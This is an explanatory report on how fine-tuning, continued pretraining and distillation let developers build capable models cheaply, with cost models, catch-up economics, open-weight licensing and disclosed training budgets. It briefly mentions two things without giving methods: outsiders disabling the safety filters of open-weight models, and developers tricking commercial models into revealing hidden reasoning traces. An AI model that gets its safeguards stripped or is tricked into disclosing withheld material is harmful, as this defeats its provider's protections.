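# How falling costs of adapting strong checkpoints change who can build capable systems

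## What it means to build on an existing model

A developer builds on an existing AI model by training it further, or by training a second model on the text it produces, instead of paying for all of the training again. These are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Few companies can afford that, but many more can afford to adapt an existing model. A government that watches only the companies developing the most capable models may miss those that adapt existing ones.

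### From random weights to a finished model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights by running an example through the network, measuring how far the output is from the right one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can continue training from it with their own data and for their own purposes.

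Training from scratch begins with random weights, and its first and largest phase is pretraining. The network receives trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and learns to predict each next one. To predict well across textbooks, program code and court rulings, it has to learn grammar, facts and much about how arguments work. For the leading models, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result, called a base model, can continue any text but makes a clumsy assistant, since it may respond to a question with more questions. The term *base checkpoint* is broader and covers any existing model from which a new project starts, whether it has had pretraining alone or later stages of training as well. The model that the new project produces is called a derivative.

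Post-training is everything after pretraining that shapes the model for use, and it relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. RL works directly on the model's own mistakes, but each attempt yields very little information. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by playing whole games without a coach and finding out only at the end who won.

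In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained a model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and general knowledge, then by training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents so that the model could handle longer inputs. Post-training consisted of SFT, preference tuning (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL. Training the larger version, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and long-document training and about 9 for post-training. The team had largely settled the recipe before those 56 days began. A developer who starts from the finished weights skips the 47 days as well as the experiments that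 led to the recipe.

Building on an existing checkpoint saves a developer the cost of the training it has already been through. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Ettinger and colleagues got a better model by running RL for longer. As post-training grows, starting from a pretrained model saves a smaller share of the total cost, unless the published weights have already gone through the expensive RL too.

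An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further, within the terms of its licence. Often the release contains only the final checkpoint. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B without its base model. Fully open releases add the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a recent one that includes a checkpoint from every major stage. The difference matters because further training on new material tends to damage what the model learned in post-training. Thinking Machines attributes this to RL, which changes only small parts of the network. A common remedy is to mix in some of the original pretraining data, which outsiders don't have if only the weights were released.

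Outsiders can modify an open-weight model however they like, easily disable its filters and share copies that cannot be recalled, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Some outsiders do more pretraining on a published checkpoint, usually with data from one field, which is called continued (or continual) pretraining. The process is the same as the Olmo team's midtraining, except that someone else paid for the trillions of tokens of training before it. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, used this approach. Its engineers started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued pretraining on mostly code, added a short period of SFT, and then ran large-scale RL on programming tasks.

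### The two senses of distillation

A developer can also build on a model without having its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is usually called distillation, a term with both a strict and a loose sense.

Distillation in the strict sense goes back to a practical problem at Google. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better answers than any single network, but running them all for every user takes too much computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained one small network, the student, to imitate a large network or a combination of networks, the teacher. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For a photograph of a BMW, a teacher assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities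 contain information about which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone leaves out.

Very small probabilities have almost no influence on training, so the method first flattens them. A network computes a raw score z for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities q by the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the score for "BMW" is 6 points above the score for "garbage truck". At T = 1 the network makes BMW about 400 times as probable; at T = 3 the ratio falls to about 7, and the student has something to learn from. It trains at the raised temperature and afterwards runs at T = 1. In one test with handwritten digits, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had adjusted a single number that biased it against that answer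 (they chose the adjustment with the test set in view).

Today most people use "distillation" loosely to mean training a weaker model on a large amount of text written by a stronger one. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, prefers the term "synthetic data", as he explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). An essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calls the loose usage an abuse of terminology (*Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026).

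Loose distillation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples written by a machine, and it has a mathematical justification. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert derives training on text from the matching of probabilities. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible passage, but there are far too many passages to add up, so one passage û that the teacher wrote stands in for all of them. The quantity to minimise is then −log p(û), where p(û) is the probability the student gives that passage, and this is exactly what SFT minimises. Thinking Machines points out that if the developer draws the passages at random from the teacher, the average over many of them aims the student at the same target as the full probabilities would. Each token carries less information than the full probabilities would, so the student needs more tokens.

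Matching a teacher's probabilities requires its weights, or a service that discloses its probabilities in full. Commercial models run behind an API, a connection through which a customer's program sends prompts and gets text back, and Lambert notes in Interconnects that these services do not expose what this method needs. Customers do get the text they pay for, but sellers can withhold the reasoning trace, the working that newer models write out before they answer, and closed services have stopped returning it. Lambert writes that in response some developers try to trick the models into revealing their traces, and developers have turned more often to open-weight teachers, whose traces are fully visible.

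Even specialists get the distinction wrong. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with smaller models that had learned from it, and Epoch AI treats these as cases of distillation in the strict sense. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the smaller models were existing Qwen and Llama models that learned through plain fine-tuning, using only the text of R1's reasoning. Epoch AI's own count of 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each is consistent with that account.

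Training a student only on text from its teacher has a known weakness. Thinking Machines compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays in positions a beginner never reaches. Once the student makes a mistake, it is in a situation its examples did not cover and is more likely to make another. In the theory of imitation learning, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the task's length, though Lambert cautions that for language models this result is more of an analogy. On-policy distillation addresses the problem by having the student write while the teacher scores every token. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, and normally a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the student. That mostly confines the method to models of one family. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek used it in 2026 to merge several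 in-house specialist models into one.

### Three routes, usually mixed

A developer who wants a capable system can train one from scratch, adapt an open checkpoint, or train a model on a stronger model's outputs. The third route still requires a model to train, which the developer must download or pretrain. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models by training open checkpoints on text from a stronger model. Olmo 3's developers trained it from scratch but also relied on other models, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that they used millions of hours of chip time to generate synthetic data. A company's claim that it trained its model independently may therefore be accurate only for the pretraining and some of the later work. Know-how also spreads through published methods and staff who change employers, and Epoch AI counts replicating rivals' innovations as a separate way for companies with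 less computing power to catch up.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a teacher that already exists. Lambert, in Interconnects, rejects the stronger conclusion that a student must always stay behind its teacher. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet owed much of its quality to distillation from the larger Claude Opus, yet Sonnet was for a time the better model. Imitation alone gives a student little chance of passing its teacher, but developers seldom stop there, and RL on the student's own attempts is not inherently limited in this way. RL is also the part of training that developers can least borrow from an existing model. Lambert points out that most of its computing cost comes from generating attempts, which must be the student's own. Developers therefore have to pay for the part of training most likely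 to take a derivative model past its teacher.

### Two yardsticks

The *share of the gap closed* compares a derivative with its starting point and with the best model available. It is the derivative's score minus the base checkpoint's, divided by the frontier model's score minus the base checkpoint's. If the base checkpoint scores 40 on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the derivative 55 and a frontier model 60, the derivative has closed 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. In an early speech recognition example from Hinton and colleagues, a single network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, ten networks together 61.1%, and one distilled network 60.8%, which is more than 80% of the improvement.

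The measure is easy to misread. If the next frontier model scores 70 on the invented benchmark, the same derivative will have closed only half the gap, even though it hasn't changed. Scores also don't rise evenly with effort, so the last five points may be harder to get than the fifteen before them.

The *compute-equivalent gain* expresses an improvement to a model as the extra training that would have had the same effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare techniques that improve a model after pretraining, measuring training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score after being improved, and an unimproved model of the same family would need an estimated C′ operations to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. For example, if fine-tuning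 that takes little compute raises the score of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from 40 to 55, and unadapted models of the same family need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 55, the gain is five.

A gain of five on one test does not make the derivative as good overall as five times the training would, since more pretraining tends to help broadly and most adaptations help in one area. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of the compute spent, so a multiplier measured on a small model need not hold for a large one. A derivative can also look closer to the frontier in score than in compute. If the frontier model that scored 60 used 20 times the base checkpoint's compute,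 the derivative that closed 75% of the score gap is still a factor of four short in compute, because its gain is only five.

Davidson and colleagues identified a policy problem in their 2023 survey. Few actors could afford a frontier training run, but the fine-tuning they surveyed typically cost under 1% of the original training, so a much wider range of people could extend what a frontier model does. This leaves open how much capability cheap adaptation recovers when tested on more than a favourable benchmark. If it recovers a great deal, it is also unclear whether controlling the few developers who train from scratch is still enough to control who has capable systems.

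## Economic models of catching up by copying and adapting

### What a follower pays

How much a developer saves by building on an existing model depends on which costs it avoids. Training from scratch means paying for exploration (E), the experiments and abandoned runs that lead to a working recipe, and then for the final training run (F). Building on someone else's model means paying for adaptation (A), which takes some experiments too, and for access (B) to a base checkpoint or a teacher:

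- training from scratch costs E + F
- a derivative costs A + B

Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, puts research and development at about 80% of the compute behind a leading model. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model, $800 million of it on research and development, and a follower downloads the weights for free and spends $50 million adapting them. The follower then has a strong model for a twentieth of what the leader spent.

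Access to a teacher is also cheap. At $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens of a stronger model's output cost $1 million. But a follower that can't download a suitable student must also pay for pretraining. Open weights save the follower both E and F, while a rival's outputs mainly save it the cost of collecting good data and finding out what works in post-training.

The leader's $1 billion is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can undo the spending, and the leader has already spent it by the time anyone can copy the model. Its investors bear that cost and recover it only if customers pay more than the cost of inference (running the model to answer requests). According to an essay in Palladium, research and training can take over half of the compute costs at major laboratories. If they take exactly half, the leader has to charge twice its inference cost to cover its compute,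 while a company that hosts someone else's open weights makes a profit at any price above the cost of inference. The follower's adaptation costs are also sunk, and it has to pay them again whenever it moves to a newer base checkpoint.

The saving from adapting released models lasts only as long as somebody keeps releasing new weights. Suppose that the effective compute of the best model (its training compute, adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold a year, that an open base checkpoint appears with a quarter of it, and that a follower's adaptation multiplies the checkpoint's effective compute by three. The adapted model then has three quarters of the best model's effective compute. If no new base appears for a year, that share falls to less than a fifth. To get back to three quarters, the follower's adaptation would have to multiply the base's effective compute by 12, or by 48 after two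 years. Training on rivals' outputs would help for a while, but the follower would still be working with an ageing base. After that, the follower has to pay for pretraining or give up competing near the frontier.

### The asymmetry condition

Developers with little compute often claim to make up for it with efficiency. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI set out the condition under which this works: an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. For a tenfold gap in compute,

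remaining gap = 10 × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

Suppose a leader has a tenfold advantage over a follower. A method that triples the efficiency of both leaves the gap unchanged, but one that multiplies the follower's efficiency by six and the leader's by two shrinks the gap to about 3.3-fold.

The essay first applies this to the poorer developers' own inventions. Scarcity can push a laboratory towards efficient methods, and a failed experiment costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek invented several techniques that others now use. But experiments take compute, some inventions pay off more at larger scale, and richer companies can outbid others for researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and reasoning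 models both came from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI concludes that if invention favours anyone, it favours the rich.

The effect of imitating a rival's methods is harder to judge, but in principle it could be large. The leader above spends $800 million on exploration and $200 million on its final run. A follower with a tenth of the money, split the same way, would spend $80 million and $20 million. If it got all the leader's findings immediately and for free, it could skip exploration and spend its whole $100 million on the final run. The leader would then outspend it on that run by two to one instead of ten to one.

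Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to replacing a follower's own experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't do if they could copy what they needed to know. A follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train with it. Quick imitation can also be incomplete. Academics came close to reproducing the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, but their version scored about 80 where the original scored 90. Well-funded developers also copy from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their work.

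Lambert is more optimistic about imitation among followers. Chinese laboratories publish detailed reports, so each can skip experiments that another has run. He thinks closed companies gain less from these reports because they are some months ahead. This difference would satisfy the asymmetry condition, but the effect may be modest. If four followers each needed $80 million of exploration and could split half of it evenly, each would pay $50 million instead. With a $20 million final run, each follower's total cost would fall 30%, from $100 million to $70 million.

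Training on a rival's outputs fits the condition best, since the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, on thin evidence, that it cuts the compute followers need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Leaders also benefit somewhat from the technique, because they distil their own large models into cheaper ones. They can deny followers access to outputs by keeping their best models in-house or choosing their customers.

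Epoch AI therefore expects compute to matter most, but doesn't rule out a surprise. That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the gap, since a several-fold saving would close a threefold gap but not a tenfold one. Epoch AI also notes that leaders could widen the gap by running more copies of better models to speed up their own research.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what falling costs like these do for rich and poor developers. They write performance p as a function of the money invested i:

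p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance costs less over time and more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. The same improvements also let a given budget buy more performance. They call this the *performance effect*, and it benefits rich developers as much as poor ones.

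In this example, capability X costs $1 billion to train in year 0, and efficiency improves fourfold a year. Three developers each spend a constant amount per model. The table shows each developer's effective compute as a multiple of what X requires, so a developer has X once its figure reaches 1.

| Year | Cost of X | Developer spending $300 million | Developer spending $20 million | Developer spending $1 million |
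|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1 | $250 million | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 3 | $16 million | 19 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 5 | $1 million | 307 | 20 | 1.02 |

The richest developer reaches X in year 1, the middle one in year 3 and the smallest in year 5. By the time the smallest has X, the richest has 307 times the compute X needs. Everyone gets X eventually, and the order never changes. The wait between any two developers, in years, is

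log(ratio of their budgets) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

or log 15 ÷ log 4, about two years, between the largest and the middle one.

Adapting a checkpoint shortens the wait. If it gives the middle developer a fivefold compute-equivalent gain that the largest developer doesn't get, the effective ratio falls from 15 to 3 and the wait falls to under ten months. Rising budgets at the top lengthen the wait by half a year for each doubling of the ratio.

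Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to new methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than others, keep their algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips, so others take longer to catch up. If a leader publishes its weights, or somebody steals them, others can reach that level of performance almost immediately.

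A leader's advantage also depends on whether extra performance remains useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement, so followers caught up. In share trading or a lawsuit, however, a small edge over an opponent can be worth a lot.

### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

Some companies give away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes this as a choice between faster progress, as outsiders improve the model, and immediate income from selling access. In its data on major releases, a model that scored 10 points higher (out of 100) than the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Large technology companies were more willing than other businesses to release weights. In the paper's theory, a company is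 most likely to release weights if it owns a substantial but not dominant share of the products that could use the model. A small company has too few products to benefit, and a dominant one hardly needs outside help.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-run benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to long-run benefits, since outsiders' work on one model helps its owner improve the next. They did not observe these long-run benefits but inferred their size by assuming that companies choose the most profitable level of openness. They would therefore also attribute a release made for prestige or by mistake to long-run benefits. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the developer gains only reputation from releasing its model and has no next generation to improve, so openness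 is much less attractive from the start.

Some companies have more immediate reasons to release or fund open models. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights let the model spread on other companies' machines. Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, explains that Nvidia does not want a few large customers to control AI, because they would design their own chips and cut into its profits. He thinks this motive has outlasted the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, though he calls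 the resignation a major setback for open models in the US.

Huang had led an open letter in favour of open weights that summer. OpenAI and Google signed it and Anthropic declined, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026). In the version published by Microsoft (2026), the letter asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Companies that sell chips or cloud hosting have an interest in cheap models because customers then have more to spend on running them.

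Companies have less reason to release their models openly as the models get better and more expensive. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert predicts that more companies will publish small, adaptable models and fewer will publish models near the frontier. Some already charge for access instead of closing their models. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) describes Kimi K3's licence, under which a company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. The threshold counts all their revenue, not just what they earn from Kimi, so a large cloud provider needs an agreement as soon as it starts selling access. Internal use is exempt. Alibaba put conditions on its flagship Qwen3.8-Max but left a 27-billion-parameter version under a permissive licence,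 while DeepSeek kept its permissive licence and raised its peak-hour prices by 350%.

Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, though the talks were at an early stage, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. In the cost model, this fee would raise B for the hosts and leave it at zero for a company that adapts the weights for its own use.

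Meta published Llama weights through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its weights, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in the latest version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. According to Epoch AI, Meta plans to eventually offer open versions of its new generation of models.

If companies stop releasing free models near the frontier, Lambert expects those that depend on them to share the cost of training, each paying a tenth or a fiftieth of the total. For the $1 billion model above, B would be $100 million or $20 million, and a derivative would still cost far less than training a model alone. Lambert calls such a consortium inevitable, but admits that his instinct is that it will fail, because good training requires a team to concentrate on its own needs rather than everyone's.

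### Does copying discourage the next frontier model?

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a market with one leading company and one rival that distils its model. The rival buys tokens from the leader at the ordinary price, and more tokens give it a better model, with diminishing returns. Customers differ in their sensitivity to quality, s. Each customer chooses the model that gives the larger benefit, s × quality − price, and buys nothing if neither benefit is positive.

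Their paper includes an example with s spread evenly from 0 to 1. The leader's model has quality 1 and price 0.6, and the rival's distilled model has quality 0.5 and price 0.15. Without the rival, the leader sells to everyone with s above 0.6, or 40% of the market. Once the rival enters, only customers with s above 0.9 stay with the leader. The leader keeps 10% of the market, the rival takes 60%, and the share who buy nothing falls from 60% to 30%. The leader's sales revenue drops by three quarters, slightly offset by revenue from the tokens it sells to the rival. Customers' total benefit rises by more than half.

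The leader can respond by distilling its own model and matching the rival's quality and price. If customers prefer the leader when the offers are equal, it wins the rival's 60% and recovers half of its lost revenue, not counting the cost of launching the extra model. Regulators could also fine the rival. Sen and colleagues prove that a large enough fine stops distillation if detection is reliable, but customers would then face a monopolist again.

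These results assume that a distilled model can never equal its teacher, which may not be true once the rival adds reinforcement learning. They also treat the leader's model as given, so they show how much the leader loses but not whether the leader would still fund a better model next year.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how long a leader has to earn its money back, using weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of text. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year, and newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. A follower that takes six months to copy a model is therefore copying one that has already lost most of its market share to ordinary competition, although the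 copy will also compete with the leader's newer models. Revenue in dollars fell much less than market share, because the market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily. According to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, many buyers elsewhere keep closed models even when open ones are cheaper and as good, because they don't know the alternatives or want a supplier that accepts legal liability.

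Zhang and colleagues conclude that the race to develop new models involves too little investment. A new model takes revenue from rivals, a private gain with no matching benefit to society, but they estimate that this revenue is only three quarters of the value customers receive without paying for it. If they are right, copying that reduces leaders' profits makes this shortfall worse.

Zhang and colleagues' model does not include any danger from the technology itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race with such a danger and counts separately the risk that each laboratory imposes on the others. Where that risk is large, slower research has a benefit, so a fall in investment caused by copying need not be a loss.

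### How providers and adapters divide the profit

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a company that makes a general model and a specialist that adapts it. The two agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. In the paper's example, the company gets 80% of the revenue, which equals the model's performance. The company brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25, so they receive 20 and 5 before costs. Some specialists improve the model, others sell it unimproved, and the rest stay out. Even a much weaker specialist can get a share, because it can refuse the deal and leave both sides with nothing.

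With a good open model available, the specialist can still earn something without a deal with the provider. If the specialist in the example could adapt an open model and earn 12 on its own, it would refuse any smaller share, and the provider could get at most 13 of the 25. Adapters therefore gain from open weights even when they keep buying a closed model.

Cheap compute alone may not help companies that adapt existing models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two competing companies that fine-tune a provider's model on the provider's own machines. As compute gets cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the two companies' profits may fall. Earlier work on falling computing costs suggests that this happens because every competitor can afford better quality, so each has to spend more to keep up. The paper assumes that the companies cannot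 download the weights and take their business elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues extend the bargain over time. An adapter gets better at working with a model family through use, so switching becomes harder. The developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, knowing that a rival will arrive later and that openness also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. If the adapter learns little from experience, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the adapter will leave. If the adapter learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but restricts openness to retain the adapter. If the adapter learns a great deal, the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, because experience now keeps the adapter from switching.

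A law requiring full openness can therefore lead adapters to do less with a model. It may make customers so hard to keep that the developer gives up its low-fee strategy and charges more. This effect can disappear if adapters can transfer their experience to a rival's model, and it requires a fee that the developer can raise. Fully permissive licences include no such fee, but Moonshot's new terms let it negotiate one with large hosts.

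## What developers have disclosed about their spending

Developers seldom publish a full budget. They usually disclose the computing used for one stage of developing one model, which news reports then compare with another developer's whole project. To compare the figures fairly, a reader has to convert them to the same unit and find out what each one leaves out.

### From FLOP to dollars

Some developers publish FLOP and others publish chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study, convert one into the other and then into money:

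cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP per second it can reach in theory. For Nvidia's H800, which DeepSeek and MiniMax used, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

At 25% utilisation, each chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $6.7 million.

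The inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35% for utilisation in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price. The same run costs $3.6 million at the favourable end of both ranges and $16.9 million at the unfavourable end. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses chips less efficiently because it consists mostly of generating attempts. The study puts RL utilisation at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. A FLOP of RL can therefore easily cost several times as much as a FLOP of pretraining, so an RL stage that uses relatively few FLOP may still be expensive.

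### What the DeepSeek and MiniMax figures cover

DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of what it took to train V3, the general-purpose model it released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and only 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

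DeepSeek's number for V3 is believable for what it counts. Using only the model's size and training data, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, a tenth fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is half of DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper chips.

DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3's base checkpoint. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks down the extra cost, again at $2 an hour:

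| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a version trained with RL alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These costs became public when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in 2025. The $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted. The R1 stage cost about 5% as much as V3's final run. Anyone can download V3, so an outsider who knew the method could in principle have made a similar model for a similar sum. Developing the method cost more, because DeepSeek first tested it on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips. DeepSeek did not say how much that work cost.

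MiniMax disclosed even less of the total cost of its reasoning model M1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the RL stage ran on 512 H800s for three weeks, about 258,000 chip-hours, at a rental cost of $534,700. That figure excludes two earlier stages, in which MiniMax continued pretraining its older model MiniMax-Text-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then did supervised fine-tuning.

The cost of the missing pretraining can be estimated from a common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. M1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 45.9 billion of its 456 billion weights for any one token. The 7.5 trillion tokens therefore needed about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $4.6 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. That is nearly nine times the cost of the RL stage, and it excludes the original pretraining of MiniMax-Text-01.

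Fortune (2025) reported that MiniMax spent $534,700 on computing to train M1, and called this nearly 200 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which experts thought had cost over $100 million to train. Including M1's continued pretraining reduces the ratio to below 20, and including the pretraining of MiniMax-Text-01 would reduce it further.

### A claim of 2,000-fold savings

A similar problem affects the most striking ratio in distillation research. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) calculated that making a distilled model with 8 billion weights is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart from scratch.

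Wani and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, with a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training Qwen3-8B comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.26 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 38% utilisation. For the distilled model, they counted the compute for the teacher to generate an estimated 600 million tokens and for the student to train on them. Generation takes 2 FLOP per weight per token because it does not adjust the weights. The two steps together take 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 622 chip-hours.

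The count leaves out the student's pretraining. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training Qwen3-8B further, so the model's total computing is the 1.26 million hours used for Qwen3-8B plus slightly more. The count also leaves out the teacher's training, which the paper's table puts at 3.8 million chip-hours.

A developer who can download both models can reasonably leave out these costs, because somebody else has paid them. But that developer can also download Qwen3-8B rather than train it from scratch, so the 622 hours are better judged by what they added to that model. Wani and colleagues report that distillation raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 76 to 86, while its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 62 to 61.1.

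The figure of 622 hours also looks too low. Wani and colleagues assumed 800,000 training examples, the number DeepSeek used for its first distilled models, with 750 tokens in each. DeepSeek's paper reports an average of 5,355 tokens, and its distilled models were trained on the data two or three times rather than once. The calculation also overestimates the teacher's compute by counting all 685 billion of its weights, when a model of this design uses about 37 billion per token. In FLOP, these errors roughly cancel out.

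DeepSeek reported using 5,000 H800-hours to create its fine-tuning data, eight times Wani and colleagues' total for the whole process. The figure is high because DeepSeek had the model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers, and generating text uses chips inefficiently. Even with a few hundred hours added for training the student, a developer who starts from a free checkpoint needs only about 1/230 of the chip-hours that pretraining takes.

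### Smaller derivatives and rented training

Smaller projects show what it costs to adapt another developer's model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the training hours for SEA-LION, a family of models that adapts American open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages. The version based on Meta's Llama, with 70 billion weights, took about 76,000 chip-hours for 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining followed by instruction tuning, which would cost about $152,000 at $2 an hour. Wani and colleagues give 7 million hours for a Llama model of the same size, so the adaptation took about 1% as much computing as the original training.

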